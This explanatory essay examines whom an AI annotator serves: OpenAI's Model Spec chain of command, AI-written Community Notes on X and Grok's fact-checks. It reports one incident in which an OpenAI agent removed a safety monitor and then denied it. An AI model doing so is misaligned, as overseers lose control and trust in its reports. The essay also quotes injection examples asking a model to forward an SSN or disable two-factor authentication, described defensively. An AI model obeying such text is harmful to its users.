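# Who the principal is when an AI annotates a third party's work

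## What is a principal, and who takes part in an annotation?

An AI annotation is a comment, fact-check, summary, label or rebuttal that an AI system writes and that people see alongside someone else's text. Social platforms, browser makers and newspapers all offer such annotations. The AI system is the annotator, and the author is the person who wrote the underlying text and did not ask for any comment on it. People can ask about an annotator, as they do about lawyers, brokers and employees, whom it acts for and what it owes to everyone else.

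In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times began attaching AI-written material to its opinion pieces. The newspaper's tool listed differing views under an early one, a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan's past in Anaheim, California. One item cited local histories that explained the 1920s Klan as white Protestant culture responding to social change, more than as a movement driven by hate. Readers objected, and the newspaper removed the annotation. Arellano wrote the column, the newspaper installed the tool, and readers saw the result under Arellano's name, so one could say the software was working for any of them.

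### The word in law and in AI

In law, a principal is a person for whom an agent acts. Under the standard definition, in the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The Restatement is published by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that summarises US common law. For example, the sellers of a house can tell their estate agent which offer to accept. Buyers may rely on the agent to be honest about the roof, but they cannot give the agent orders.

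Benefit without control does not make someone a principal. A trustee must manage property for the good of a beneficiary, but is not the beneficiary's agent, because the beneficiary ordinarily cannot direct the trustee.

Software fits this scheme badly, because a program cannot agree to anything. In its commentary, the Institute treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court considering the Los Angeles Times tool would therefore focus on the company that ran it.

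Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, borrowed the word and use it more loosely. In their usage, a principal is a party whose instructions the model follows, and training takes the place of the agent's consent. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic adds that the model also acts on its principals' behalf. Anthropic distinguishes principals from people whose interests the model should weigh but whose instructions it need not follow. The working definition for annotators combines both parts: a principal is a person or body on whose behalf the annotator acts and whose instructions it follows.

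### Instructing, benefiting and being affected

People confuse three relations when they say that software works for someone. They may mean that the person can instruct it, that its makers intend it to benefit them, or only that its output affects them.

Two parties can usually instruct an annotator. The deployer (the "developer" in OpenAI's documents) is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its standing instructions. The requester is the person who triggers a particular annotation, for instance by tagging a chatbot or clicking a button. Some annotators have no requester, because a program picks the texts.

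The intended beneficiary is usually the reader, meaning anyone who sees the annotation, whether or not they asked for it. Someone who scrolls past a fact-check benefits from its accuracy but cannot tell the annotator to check a different claim.

An affected party is someone whose interests count but whose instructions do not bind the annotator. Authors are the clearest example. Readers who never asked for an annotation are also affected parties, as is anyone the text mentions.

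Different people can hold these roles in a single exchange. Suppose a user tags a chatbot under a rival's post, hoping for a humiliating reply, but the company behind the chatbot set it up to inform people reading the thread. The user instructs the chatbot, and the readers are meant to benefit. The rival cannot steer the reply and has the most to lose if it is wrong.

### OpenAI's chain of command

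OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is the most detailed public account of whose instructions a model should follow. The newest edition is dated 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argued that more capable models have to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command, the order of priority among instructions from different sources, "fundamentally unchanged".

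OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. From top to bottom, the levels are:

- Root: rules that only OpenAI can make, in the Spec itself, and that no message can override. Most of them are prohibitions.
- System: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary by product or by type of user, such as by age. It may send them in messages that neither the developer nor the user ever sees.
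- Developer: instructions from the customer who builds on OpenAI's models. For an annotator this is normally the deployer.
- User: instructions from the end user. For an annotator this is the requester, if there is one.
- Guideline: defaults that context alone can displace. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has thereby lifted the default against swearing.
- No authority: the model's own earlier messages, the output of tools such as a web search, and quoted text, images and other untrusted material inside anyone's message.

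The model first collects every candidate instruction from the Spec and the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. It then discards any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes, and follows the rest. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor that may give only hints. When a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model keeps giving hints.

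An annotator would work through the same steps. Suppose its deployer has asked for neutral notes with sources, and a requester asks for a sneering one. The request conflicts with the deployer's instruction, so the annotator disregards it and writes a neutral note. If the post contains the line "please quote me in full", the annotator treats that line as a fact about the post because, unlike the deployer's and requester's instructions, it has no level of authority.

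OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* divides the Spec into a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults that people can change. Its example of a default is the policy against abuse. A user who asks the model to roast them should generally get the roast, which is easy to accept because the user is waiving their own protection. But someone who asks for a roast of another person's post is waiving a stranger's protection. The ranking of instructions does not account for this difference, so any protection for the stranger has to come from the content of another rule.

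### Authority belongs to messages

OpenAI assigns authority to messages according to the role under which they arrive. A developer can send the model any sequence of developer and user messages, and the user role is also a catch-all for data the model needs to see. OpenAI acknowledges that a model running inside another company's application cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or what that end user will see. An annotator that runs unattended may get all its messages from the deployer. Readers who send no messages have no authority under this scheme.

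The same arrangement makes the treatment of the author's words depend partly on formatting. Inside quotation marks, or in a field marked as untrusted, they carry no authority. If a requester pastes them into a message as plain text, they look like the requester's own. OpenAI's answer is to have the model stop and ask whenever the origin of an instruction is unclear and the action could be costly. Its example is a pasted article on productivity that ends with a request to search the user's email for a social security number and forward the results. (Instructions that authors hide in their texts on purpose are a subject of their own.)

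The rule against obeying quoted text has been in the Spec since its first edition. Mowshowitz's 2024 commentary on that edition, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, reproduces the rule, which says that the model must treat any instructions inside quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information.

The one exception is delegation, in which an applicable higher-level instruction gives authority to text that has none of its own. OpenAI describes a user who tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company's internal wiki. The user's instruction gives the wiki page authority, but only within limits. If the page includes directions to disable two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access, the model should report them and ask before acting, because the user probably didn't intend for it to follow them.

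A deployer could delegate to authors some say over how their work is annotated. For example, it could tell its annotator to honour any request on a page not to summarise that page. The annotator would then have to follow the author's request, but only on the deployer's authority, which the deployer could withdraw the next day without telling anyone.

### How third parties count

Authors have no authority under the Spec, but their interests matter at several points. In the root-level section on the letter and spirit of instructions, OpenAI tells the model to work out what an instruction means by considering the plausible goals and preferences of "stakeholders", who include third parties as well as developers, users and OpenAI. If a requester types "respond to this" under a post, the annotator has to choose between a summary, a correction and an attack, and can legitimately consider that the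 author would likely want a fair reading. But this consideration applies only to interpreting the instruction, so the passage gives the author very little when the deployer has stated plainly what it wants.

In a separate principle on side effects, OpenAI asks the model to tailor its actions narrowly to the objective and to favour approaches that disrupt the user and "non-users" as little as possible and are easy to reverse. Its list of side effects includes sending emails and modifying external documents. A public annotation seems to belong on this list, because it changes what strangers see next to a person's work. It is also hard to reverse fully, because a deployer can delete a wrong note but cannot reach the people who have already read it.

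Some root-level rules protect authors more directly. In another worked example, a developer has set up a library assistant to print any book in full, and a user asks for a story about four clever bunnies. The model declines because OpenAI's rule on creators' rights outranks the developer, and it offers a summary, a character list or an analysis of the themes instead. The story's author took no part in the exchange but was protected by the rule OpenAI had already written. That protection covers copying, and an annotator might produce any of the three substitutes.

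OpenAI also restricts what the model may do out of sympathy for an outsider. The model may pursue only the goals that its applicable instructions entail. It may push back politely, but it must not act as an enforcer of law or morality. If a user is in a dispute with a colleague, the model can suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message them on its own initiative. An annotator that found its deployer's standing instructions unfair to authors could tell the deployer so, but it could not act on the authors' behalf.

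The 2026 edition strengthens the author's position in some ways and weakens it in others. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains care partly as attention to the circumstances of those affected and respect for social and professional norms, which is broad enough to include authors. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information, which can also protect a third party.

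However, OpenAI lowered the principle on side effects from root level to user level, so a user or developer can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. That may well be right for users, but an author whose work is being annotated is not the user, and other people can now switch off a safeguard that nobody could switch off before.

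Two further additions concern requesters. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, preferences that the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. A chatbot that remembers a requester's politics therefore may not use them to set aside a deployer's demand for neutrality. Cornelißen also describes a rule that information suited to a private answer may be out of place in an email or a shared document. This rule matters whenever an annotator replies publicly to a requester's question. Newsroom America adds that the model should not take sides merely because it guesses that someone would like it to, although users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective.

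All of this describes intended behaviour. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

The Spec also covers only OpenAI's models. Other companies may copy it, because it is in the public domain, but they don't have to, and Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. Even when a deployer builds on OpenAI's models, readers may learn little about the instructions behind an annotation. OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind a model's behaviour in its own consumer products, but only encourages outside developers to do the same.

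### Who fills which role

Who fills these roles varies between annotation products. In Community Notes, on the social platform X, contributors propose notes on posts, and other contributors' ratings determine which notes the public sees. AI systems now write some of the proposed notes. Chatbots such as xAI's Grok reply when a user tags them under a post. Browser assistants comment on whatever page a person has open. Publishers' tools, like the one at the Los Angeles Times, add material to the publication's own articles.

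| Product | Who sets the instructions | Who triggers the annotation | Who reads it | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform note | The operator of the note-writing bot, within the platform's rules | Users who request a note, or the bot's own program | Anyone who sees the post, once raters have approved the note | A user of the platform |
| Chatbot called into a thread | The company that runs the chatbot | The user who tags it | Everyone who reads the thread | Usually another user |
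| Browser assistant | The maker of the browser or extension | The person browsing | Usually that person alone | The writer of the page |
| Publisher's tool | The publisher, often with an outside supplier | The publisher, or a reader who opens the annotation | The publication's readers | A staff columnist or outside contributor |

The browser assistant is most like an ordinary agent with a client, since the person who asks for the annotation also reads it. In a thread, thousands of people may read an annotation that one person requested. With the publisher's tool, the deployer has often commissioned the text that the tool disputes. The columnist who wrote that text may be able to telephone the editor but has no say in what the annotator writes.

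The author's place is the same in all four products. The author supplies the text being annotated and is often the one who suffers when the annotation is wrong. OpenAI's list of errors that a model can make while carrying out a task it has understood includes "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person", which social media may then amplify. Yet the chain of command gives the author's words no authority.

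A text should not be able to command its annotator, because a dishonest author could then write their own fact-check. This rules out following the author's orders, but it doesn't settle how much the author's interests should weigh, or who should speak for them when the deployer and the requester both want a harsh note. A requester who dislikes an annotation can ask for another, and a deployer can rewrite the standing instructions. An author whose accurate post carries a false correction can do neither, and may not even know the correction is there.

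## Whom does an AI that writes platform notes serve?

X shows a proposed note on a post to the public only after enough other people have rated it helpful, including people who usually disagree with one another. This rule gives the post's author a protection that a chain of command does not. X has let AI systems propose notes under this rule since September 2025, and they now write more than half of the notes that the public sees. The developers who run these bots, the users who request notes, the volunteers who rate them and X itself all influence the result, so there is a case for calling each of them the principal.

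### From a flagged post to a visible note

Users start the process by pressing a button that requests a note or by asking X's chatbot under the post whether it is true, which X counts as a weaker signal. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by X's own Community Notes team, describes how X sorts flagged posts into four feeds for the bots, based on the strength of the demand for a note. In June 2026 the largest feed took in about 24,400 posts a day, and a single indirect signal was enough to put a post there. The smallest took in about 430 a day, all with explicit requests from several users. Because those requests take time to accumulate, the median post was about ten hours old in the smallest feed, compared with three in the largest.

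Almost anyone can run a bot. According to Columbia Journalism Review, applicants need a verified phone number and email address and must not already be in the Community Notes programme. The bot must then pass a trial on its 50 most recent submissions. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse filter, and enough must score well with a model that uses past ratings to predict whether a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Of 65 accounts that entered the trial, 32 went on to publish notes for rating, and 19 of those are still active.

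According to X's developer documentation, a bot that has passed can ask for eligible posts, send a draft for automatic evaluation and submit a note. The developer decides how the bot handles everything in between. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe a bot they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One model, a version of Grok, searched the web and X for evidence. A second, from OpenAI, decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The bot dropped 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because people were unlikely to see them as misleading, and another 6.9% because it found too little evidence. Some developers keep a person involved. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a bot that handles only rumours about US elections and submits nothing until DiResta has approved the draft.

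Contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons. The rating form tells them when an AI wrote it. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings to appear under the post and at least five to be judged "not helpful". Most notes reach neither outcome. In *Briefing*, written with the publication Indicator in October 2026, DiResta (2026) put the share of notes stuck in the "Needs More Ratings" category at 88%, much the same as over the previous three years. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one.

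The verdicts also determine how many notes a bot may write. X calculates a bot's hit rate by subtracting its "not helpful" notes from its "helpful" ones and dividing by the total, leaving out notes that too few people have rated. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If eight of the last ten notes with a verdict were rated "not helpful", the limit drops to two a day. A developer who wants to publish many notes therefore has to write notes that raters find helpful.

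### What the bridging algorithm measures

X does not simply count votes. It converts each rating to a number (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) and fits a model to the whole table of ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean is the average across all ratings, and the rater intercept measures how generous a particular rater is. The two factors, one for the rater and one for the note, represent viewpoint. X learns each rater's factor from that person's past ratings, without asking about politics, but Li and Bakker note that it lines up closely with ideology, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right. A note's factor shows which side it appeals to. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model accounts for these other terms, and it serves as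 the note's helpfulness score.

The product of the rater and note factors changes sign from one side to the other, so a note factor that raises the predicted rating from a right-leaning rater lowers it for a left-leaning one. Only the note intercept raises both predictions, so a note needs approval from both sides to get a high intercept.

For example, suppose the overall mean is 0.40, all raters are equally generous, and raters have a factor of either −1 or +1.

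| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note intercept | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Note factor | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Predicted rating from the left (factor −1) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Predicted rating from the right (factor +1) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

If 90 right-leaning and 10 left-leaning people rate both notes, note B has the better average, 0.91 against about 0.84, and would win an ordinary vote. But note A has a much higher intercept, and only note A would appear at the 0.40 threshold. X's guide to the algorithm has for years listed that figure as the basic threshold for display, although X can change it and also applies other tests.

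In practice, X starts with the ratings and searches for the intercepts and factors that best reproduce them. The procedure penalises large values, and penalises large intercepts more than large factors, so it attributes approval to viewpoint where possible. The penalty also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, which matters when comparing AI and human notes.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes a further filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along ideological lines. A note with dozens of mostly favourable ratings can still fail because the support came from one side.

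This kind of agreement is an imperfect test of whether a note is true. DiResta recounts a claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement all disputed it, and both people and bots proposed notes, but none passed. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on simulated raters and found that it suppressed a substantial fraction of genuinely helpful notes. The opposite error, passing an inaccurate note, seems rarer, at least on medical subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a study that judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. A rule that errs towards showing no note is fairly good for an author but worse for readers, who miss corrections they could have used.

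### Drafts written on request

In February 2026, X added a second way for AI to write notes, called Collaborative Notes. An existing contributor requests a note, and an AI model, which X did not name at launch, writes the first draft, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the model can revise the text in response. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) contrasts this collaboration on a live platform with earlier laboratory work on fact-checking by people and AI together.

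At first, only requests from "Top Writers" on English-language posts produced a draft, according to Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026). To suggest changes, contributors needed a sufficient record of writing notes that others had rated helpful. Miller and colleagues report that only 3.5% of the people who wrote notes in June 2026 met the Top Writer criteria.

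A user who presses the request button can point at a post and suggest a source, but this also lets some contributors to a collaborative note object to a sentence and later check whether their suggestion made it into the note, and why. That is closer to giving instructions, although the model does not have to adopt their suggestions.

### Do raters prefer the bots' notes?

Two studies compared AI notes with human ones, and their headline figures seem to conflict. From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker ran a bot that wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

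The human notes reached the public more often, 18.02% of them compared with 13.07% of the bot's. But the bot started later, because X offered it a post only after enough users had flagged that post, while people could write notes at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

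Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. Their main analysis looked at individual ratings and allowed for differences between raters and between notes. Among raters at the political centre, AI authorship added about 0.10 to a rating on the scale from 0 to 1. The average share of ratings that were "helpful" was higher for AI notes in all three political groups:

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
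|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The gain was about 11 points on the left and 13 in the middle, but only 6 on the right. In the fitted equation, the bot's advantage falls to zero at a rater factor of about 0.55 on the right, but not until about −1.0 on the left, so strongly right-leaning raters did not prefer the bot's notes. The bot relied more than human writers did on Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes, while human writers more often cited posts on X. This difference in sources may partly explain the imbalance, but Li and Bakker did not test it.

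The second analysis recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Slightly more AI notes would have qualified for display, 2.40% against 1.89%, but that gap could easily be chance. Direct comparisons also suggest a modest preference for AI notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54.4% of the rest.

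R Street took a much wider sample, counting all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. The public saw 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", the number of notes rated helpful divided by the number that received any verdict. The rate was 88.8% for AI notes (5,673 of 6,391) and 68.5% for human notes (35,118 of 51,248).

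The raw display rates point in opposite directions because the two studies compared different things:

| Study | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.07% | 18.02% | One bot and human writers, on the same posts |
| R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% | All bots and all human writers, on any posts |

The human rate halves between the first row and the second. Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts that users had flagged and their bot had chosen, where people were paying attention and a note had a reasonable chance of success. R Street included every human note, many of them on obscure posts that few raters ever see. Bots cannot write notes on such posts unless a user has flagged them. The AI rate also rises, since R Street's figure covers 24 accounts and Li and Bakker's covers only one, but the fall in the human rate accounts for about two thirds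 of the change in the gap between the two rates.

Li and Bakker's comparison is the better guide to quality because it holds the post constant. Among AI and human notes written within half an hour of each other on the same post, the display rates were almost equal, at 21.57% and 20.69%, although the comparison included barely 100 notes of each kind. R Street's success rate is harder to interpret because it leaves out the large majority of notes, which never received a verdict, and because a developer can raise it by deleting notes that are doing badly before the verdict arrives.

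Both studies found that the bots' main fault was correcting posts that needed no correction. In R Street's data, 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included "note not needed" as a reason, against 42.4% for human notes. One bot correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. Li and Bakker found the same weakness in their own bot, even though they had given it information about the author and the replies to help it recognise satire. In cases like these, the bot proposed to mark a post as misleading when its author had made no false claim.

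### Can a bot clear a post?

Contributors who write a note must classify the post as either potentially misleading or not misleading. R Street found that human writers chose "misleading" in 82.4% of their notes and AI writers in 100%. It attributed the difference to X's interface, saying that bots have no way to submit a note that classifies a post as not misleading.

X's guide for developers contradicts this. It lists both classification values and exempts "not misleading" notes from the tags that the other value requires. The guide is out of date in at least one respect, since its instructions still require test mode for every request, and X may have changed what the live system accepts. But R Street inferred the restriction from the pattern in the data, and the documentation is more direct evidence. More likely, bots can mark a post "not misleading" and their developers have not set them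 up to do it.

The design of the bots supports the same conclusion. They draw on feeds of posts that users already suspect. X's instructions to its own note-writing model let it decline if a post is not misleading, and Li and Bakker's bot had a similar step, so both bots submit nothing on posts they classify as sound. That makes sense for a developer who has a limited quota and needs to keep a high hit rate.

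An author gets little from these bots. Suppose several users flag an accurate post because they dislike its conclusion. A bot checks the claim, finds good evidence for it and writes no note. Neither the author nor the readers learn that the post passed, whereas a human contributor might have written a note defending it. The best result an author can get from these bots is no note, even if R Street turns out to be right about the interface.

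### X runs most of the bots

AI's share of visible notes grew quickly. In an early count, Columbia Journalism Review found eight accounts writing between 5 and 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator put the average at 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. It later reported that eight bots wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator said power over the programme was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

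That description did not last. In the autumn, X's engineers published their paper on the Community Writer, which X itself operates through several accounts. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown to the public. DiResta calculated that in September, six accounts running the Community Writer produced 55% of all visible notes and more than 90% of all notes by AI writers.

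The Community Writer works on a scale that few outsiders could afford. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and write up to three candidate notes each, and filters remove the ones that raters would probably reject. After submission, the system checks incoming ratings every 60 seconds and can delete a failing note after only three ratings. In June it produced about 240,000 drafts, counting retries and revisions. About 40,000 went forward, and about 3,600 reached the public.

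Miller and colleagues stress that the system uses the same public interface as other bots, passes the same trial and has the same quotas. DiResta accepts that people still approve every note, but points out that X runs its own models on its own systems, while outsiders have to pay for Grok and for access to posts on X, which are among the sources that notes cite most. By DiResta's count, raters found about 9% of X's AI notes helpful, a rate in line with other leading bots and below some of the most prolific human writers. Both accounts can be right, because X follows the same rules as everyone else but has far more resources to exploit them. Its share therefore owes more to volume and speed than to better notes.

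It is also unclear how much human writing the bots have replaced. Among posts with a visible note in June, 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors saw the AI note and felt no need to add another. It could equally mean that fewer people were writing. Indicator described research that found that contributors, notes and ratings fell in the three months after Grok's launch. However, R Street found that human output was roughly stable between September 2025 and March 2026, at 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, which suggests that the bots were mostly adding to human notes during that period.

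### Developer, requester, rater or platform

The developer of an independent bot decides what it writes, and so easily meets the working definition of a principal. DiResta chose her bot's subject and models and can veto any draft. In *World's First AI Community Note*, nathanpmyoung reported that the notes from another independently run bot had been seen more than 700,000 times in three weeks. R Street recounts that this bot's first version produced too many poor notes, and that its developer responded with a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions. X cannot see how a developer builds a bot, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

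Requesters have a weaker claim to be the principal. They trigger the annotation, and X gives more weight to people whose earlier requests led to successful notes. The Community Writer's prompt can also include the sources that requesters suggest most often. But a requester cannot tell the bot what conclusion to reach, and the bot may decline to write anything, as Li and Bakker's did for more than a third of the posts it retrieved. Only the Top Writers who commission collaborative notes are closer to being clients.

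X presents the raters as having the final say. When it announced the programme, it insisted that humans were "still in charge", according to MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X*, and Miller and colleagues call human contributors the "ultimate authority". Raters have blocked inaccurate notes, including two bot-written notes that Columbia Journalism Review found. One dated an event in September 2025 to after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, apparently without accounting for his second term, and the other called Trump a private citizen.

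But the raters' veto over publication does not give them authority over the writer. A barrister adapts a speech to the jury and needs its approval, yet works for the client. Raters cannot tell an independent bot which posts to examine or what to write about them. If its developer asks for a harsh note, the bot writes one, and the raters can only keep it from the public. They are also volunteers who see a small part of what bots produce. The Community Writer received 22% of all ratings in June while supplying 52% of visible notes. This is an efficient use of volunteers' time, mainly because the system filters out weak notes beforehand, but the filtering also means that software rejects most drafts before any person sees them.

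Raters have a deeper influence on X's own bot. X trained one of its writing models on which notes people had found helpful. Another component compares each draft with the system's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures. This resembles delegation in OpenAI's chain of command, where a deployer gives authority to material that otherwise has none. The raters' preferences shape the notes because X chose to use them, and X could retrain the model on something else.

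Whether X is the principal depends on which bot wrote the note. X sets the trial, the feeds, the quotas and the scoring rule for every bot, and no developer can override them. That alone does not make X the principal of an independent bot, any more than a stock exchange is the client of every broker who trades on it. For the Community Writer, however, X is also the deployer. It wrote the prompts, chose the training data and can switch the system off. That system produces most of the AI notes that reach the public, so X is the principal behind a typical AI note.

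A post's author can request another review once a note is showing, but has no say, as author, in which post is chosen, how the note is drafted or how it is scored. The author figures in the process mainly as data for the model that selects posts for the Community Writer, which considers the author's follower count, posting history and earlier notes, and whether the account is a known parody. Raters can protect an author by marking a note as unnecessary, and often do, but they are strangers judging the note and have no duty to find out what the author meant. The bridging rule protects an author well against a correction that only political opponents like, but not when people on both sides misread the post in the same way.

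## Whom does a chatbot serve when it is called under someone else's post?

On X, a user can reply to a stranger's post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer from Grok in the same thread. Nobody rates the answer before it appears, so it arrives much sooner than a Community Note. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) measured a median delay of 59 seconds in January and February 2026. On posts that eventually got a visible note, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok.

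The requester chooses the post and words the question. The deployer, Elon Musk's company xAI, trains the model and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that Grok receives with every request. The post's author has no special standing but can tag the bot like anyone else. An author whom Grok has contradicted can become a requester and ask it to look again, perhaps offering better evidence. However, a second answer doesn't remove the first, and Wack and Warren note that X now reserves Grok's replies for paying subscribers at busy times.

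### What requesters want

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from the bot's first three months on X, March to May 2025. In about 80%, the user was replying to something in an existing thread. A language model sorted the requests by purpose, and two research assistants checked a sample of 500. Users asked general questions in 36.6% of requests, tried to verify a claim in 17.8%, sought an opinion or material for a debate in 12.5%, and joked in 9.9%.

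Few other people saw the answers. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, which led Bobek and colleagues to suggest that Grok may work more as a private resource than as a public intervention. That describes the typical exchange fairly well, but it fits badly when a post goes viral. In *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, Al Jazeera counted 434 replies tagging Grok under a single post by Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. An author in that position faces hundreds of separate answers, which may conflict.

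Only 0.4% of the requests counted as harassment, a category that included asking Grok to define a word "for this idiot". The true share of hostile requests is probably higher, because a polite question can have a hostile purpose. Wack and Warren looked only at requests to verify a post and had a language model judge whether each was sincere. It classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question, and spot checks showed that some users had tagged the bot to mock the poster. Repeat users also seem more argumentative. Most people in the 2025 sample called on Grok only once, and 10.3% of their requests were about a debate, compared with 18.6% among those who came back.

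Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) made the largest count of fact-checking requests. In *@Grok Is This True?*, they found 1,671,841 in English between February and September 2025, addressed either to Grok or to the bot that the search company Perplexity runs on X. According to Wack and Warren, the latest version of the paper, dated September 2026 and retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, lowers the total to 1,555,275.

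Grok's requesters were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's were much more likely to be Democrats. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to question posts by Republicans, so many Republicans had their posts questioned by other Republicans. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. The requesters' politics are unlikely to explain this, because the two bots' requesters leaned in opposite directions, and earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters had found the same pattern.

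### A bot that can agree with the author

Grok often confirms the post it is asked about. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of verification requests from January and February 2026 and traced them to 29,294 posts that were still online and were not replies. Grok had answered on 24,439 of these. It judged 40.0% of them true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge the rest. Of the posts it judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true.

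Community Notes did little for the same authors. No one had written a note on 84.4% of the posts, and only 3.3% displayed one. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, and raters marked these "helpful" more often than critical notes (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%), but X displayed none of them. According to X's documentation, only notes calling a post potentially misleading can appear on it. Wack and Warren found this rule in the published scoring code, where both rules that promote a note to display skip any note classified as "not misleading". X says it plans to change this.

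The difference matters to an author whose post is accurate. With a system that only flags problems, like the note-writing bots, such an author gets silence at best, which could equally mean that nobody has looked. Grok can say publicly that the author is right, so an honest author can gain from being questioned.

Professional fact-checkers are closer to Community Notes in this respect. Across 39 organisations, only 8% of published verdicts were "true". The exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers and rated claims true in 73.7% of its checks. So the high rate of confirmation may have less to do with AI than with who picks the claims. An organisation that picks its own claims tends to look for false ones, while one that takes questions from the public also hears about true statements that people find hard to believe.

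When Grok wrongly confirms a false post, it gives the author an endorsement that a system built only to flag false posts could not. Because Grok gives a verdict on nearly everything, it also has many more chances than such a system to contradict someone who was right. Wack and Warren had one of Perplexity's models recheck a sample of Grok's verdicts. Where the model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones, and it found 100 of 167 posts with mixed verdicts to be accurate.

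By these figures, Grok confirmed about 63% of the accurate posts, called about 14% false and gave a mixed answer on the rest, assuming Perplexity's judgments are correct and hold for the whole sample. The estimate is rough because Perplexity's model makes mistakes too. X displayed a critical note on only 1.6% of the posts that Grok judged true. Someone whose post is accurate is therefore much more likely to be wrongly contradicted by Grok than by a visible note, although far fewer people will usually see Grok's reply.

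### How often the verdicts are right

Scoring a bot against professional fact-checkers is hard because they often disagree with one another. For the latest version of their paper, Renault and colleagues hired three fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3, then the current model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. A sample of 188 posts is too small to establish a 1.4-point difference, so the model agreed with the professionals about as often as they agreed with one another.

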